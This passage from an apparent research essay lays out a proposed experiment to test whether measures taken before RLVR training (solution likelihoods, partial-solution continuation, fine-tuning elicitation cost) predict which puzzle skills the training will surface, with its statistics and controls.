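A direct test of the measures could use one open model and 40 families of generated puzzles. For each family, a program would supply new problems, a correct solution to each, and a similar solution with one error. One copy of the model would practise 20 of the families, and a second copy the other 20. Both would then train on unrelated text until they rarely solved the puzzles they had practised. Because each family would be familiar to one copy and new to the other, differences in difficulty between families would largely cancel out.

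Before RLVR, the researchers would sample 1,024 attempts from the model at each test problem. They would also calculate the log-probability of the correct solution, how far it exceeds that of the wrong one, and how much more often the model succeeds when given the first quarter of a solution than when it starts unaided. They would fine-tune spare copies of the model on a few hundred examples to measure the EDL. They could not use likelihood ratios against the RLVR model as predictors, because that model would not exist yet, but they could use a stronger model in its place.

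The researchers would use ten extra families to choose a cut-off for each measure, and publish the cut-offs before the main training. They would also decide in advance what counts as a skill having appeared. For example, the model might have to solve at least half of a set of new problems after 500 updates, in at least two of three runs. They would measure how much training the skill took by counting the attempts sampled before the model reached that level.

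| | Skill appears within the budget | Skill does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Measure was above the cut-off | Correct prediction | False positive |
| Measure was below the cut-off | False negative | Correct prediction |

The key comparison would cover only problem families with no successes in the first samples. Pass@k is the same for all of these, so any measure that predicts which of them the model will learn adds information. The unit of analysis should be the family rather than the problem, because a model that learns one HAS puzzle tends to learn them all. Counting by family limits precision. If a measure missed 6 of 20 skills that later appeared, its false-negative rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. A study of this size could distinguish a good measure from a useless one, but could not rank several good ones.

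An apparent false positive may come from the training rather than the measure. A measure that favoured HAS would have looked wrong after ordinary RLVR but right after the two-stage version. The researchers should therefore run both kinds of training and report the errors for each separately. Training that supplies partial solutions could be a third condition, but it gives the model outside ideas.

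An apparent false negative may mean that RLVR taught the skill from scratch. Comparing the copy that practised the family with the copy that never did can check this. If both learn equally quickly, the earlier practice probably had little lasting effect, and the low value correctly indicated that the skill was not latent. If the practised copy needs only a tenth as many attempts, the practice had a lasting effect, and a measure with the same low value for both copies failed to detect it.

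There appear to be no published results from a comparison like this. Nguyen and colleagues came close when they found that the base model's correct solutions had lower perplexity on problems where RLVR later raised the success rate. But their method needed correct solutions from the base model, so it can't be used on problems the base model never solved. For those problems, it is unknown whether the likelihood of a supplied solution predicts what RLVR will achieve, whether the model's success at continuing from a partial solution predicts it better, and whether a skill that takes few bits to elicit by fine-tuning also takes few attempts to learn from rewards.
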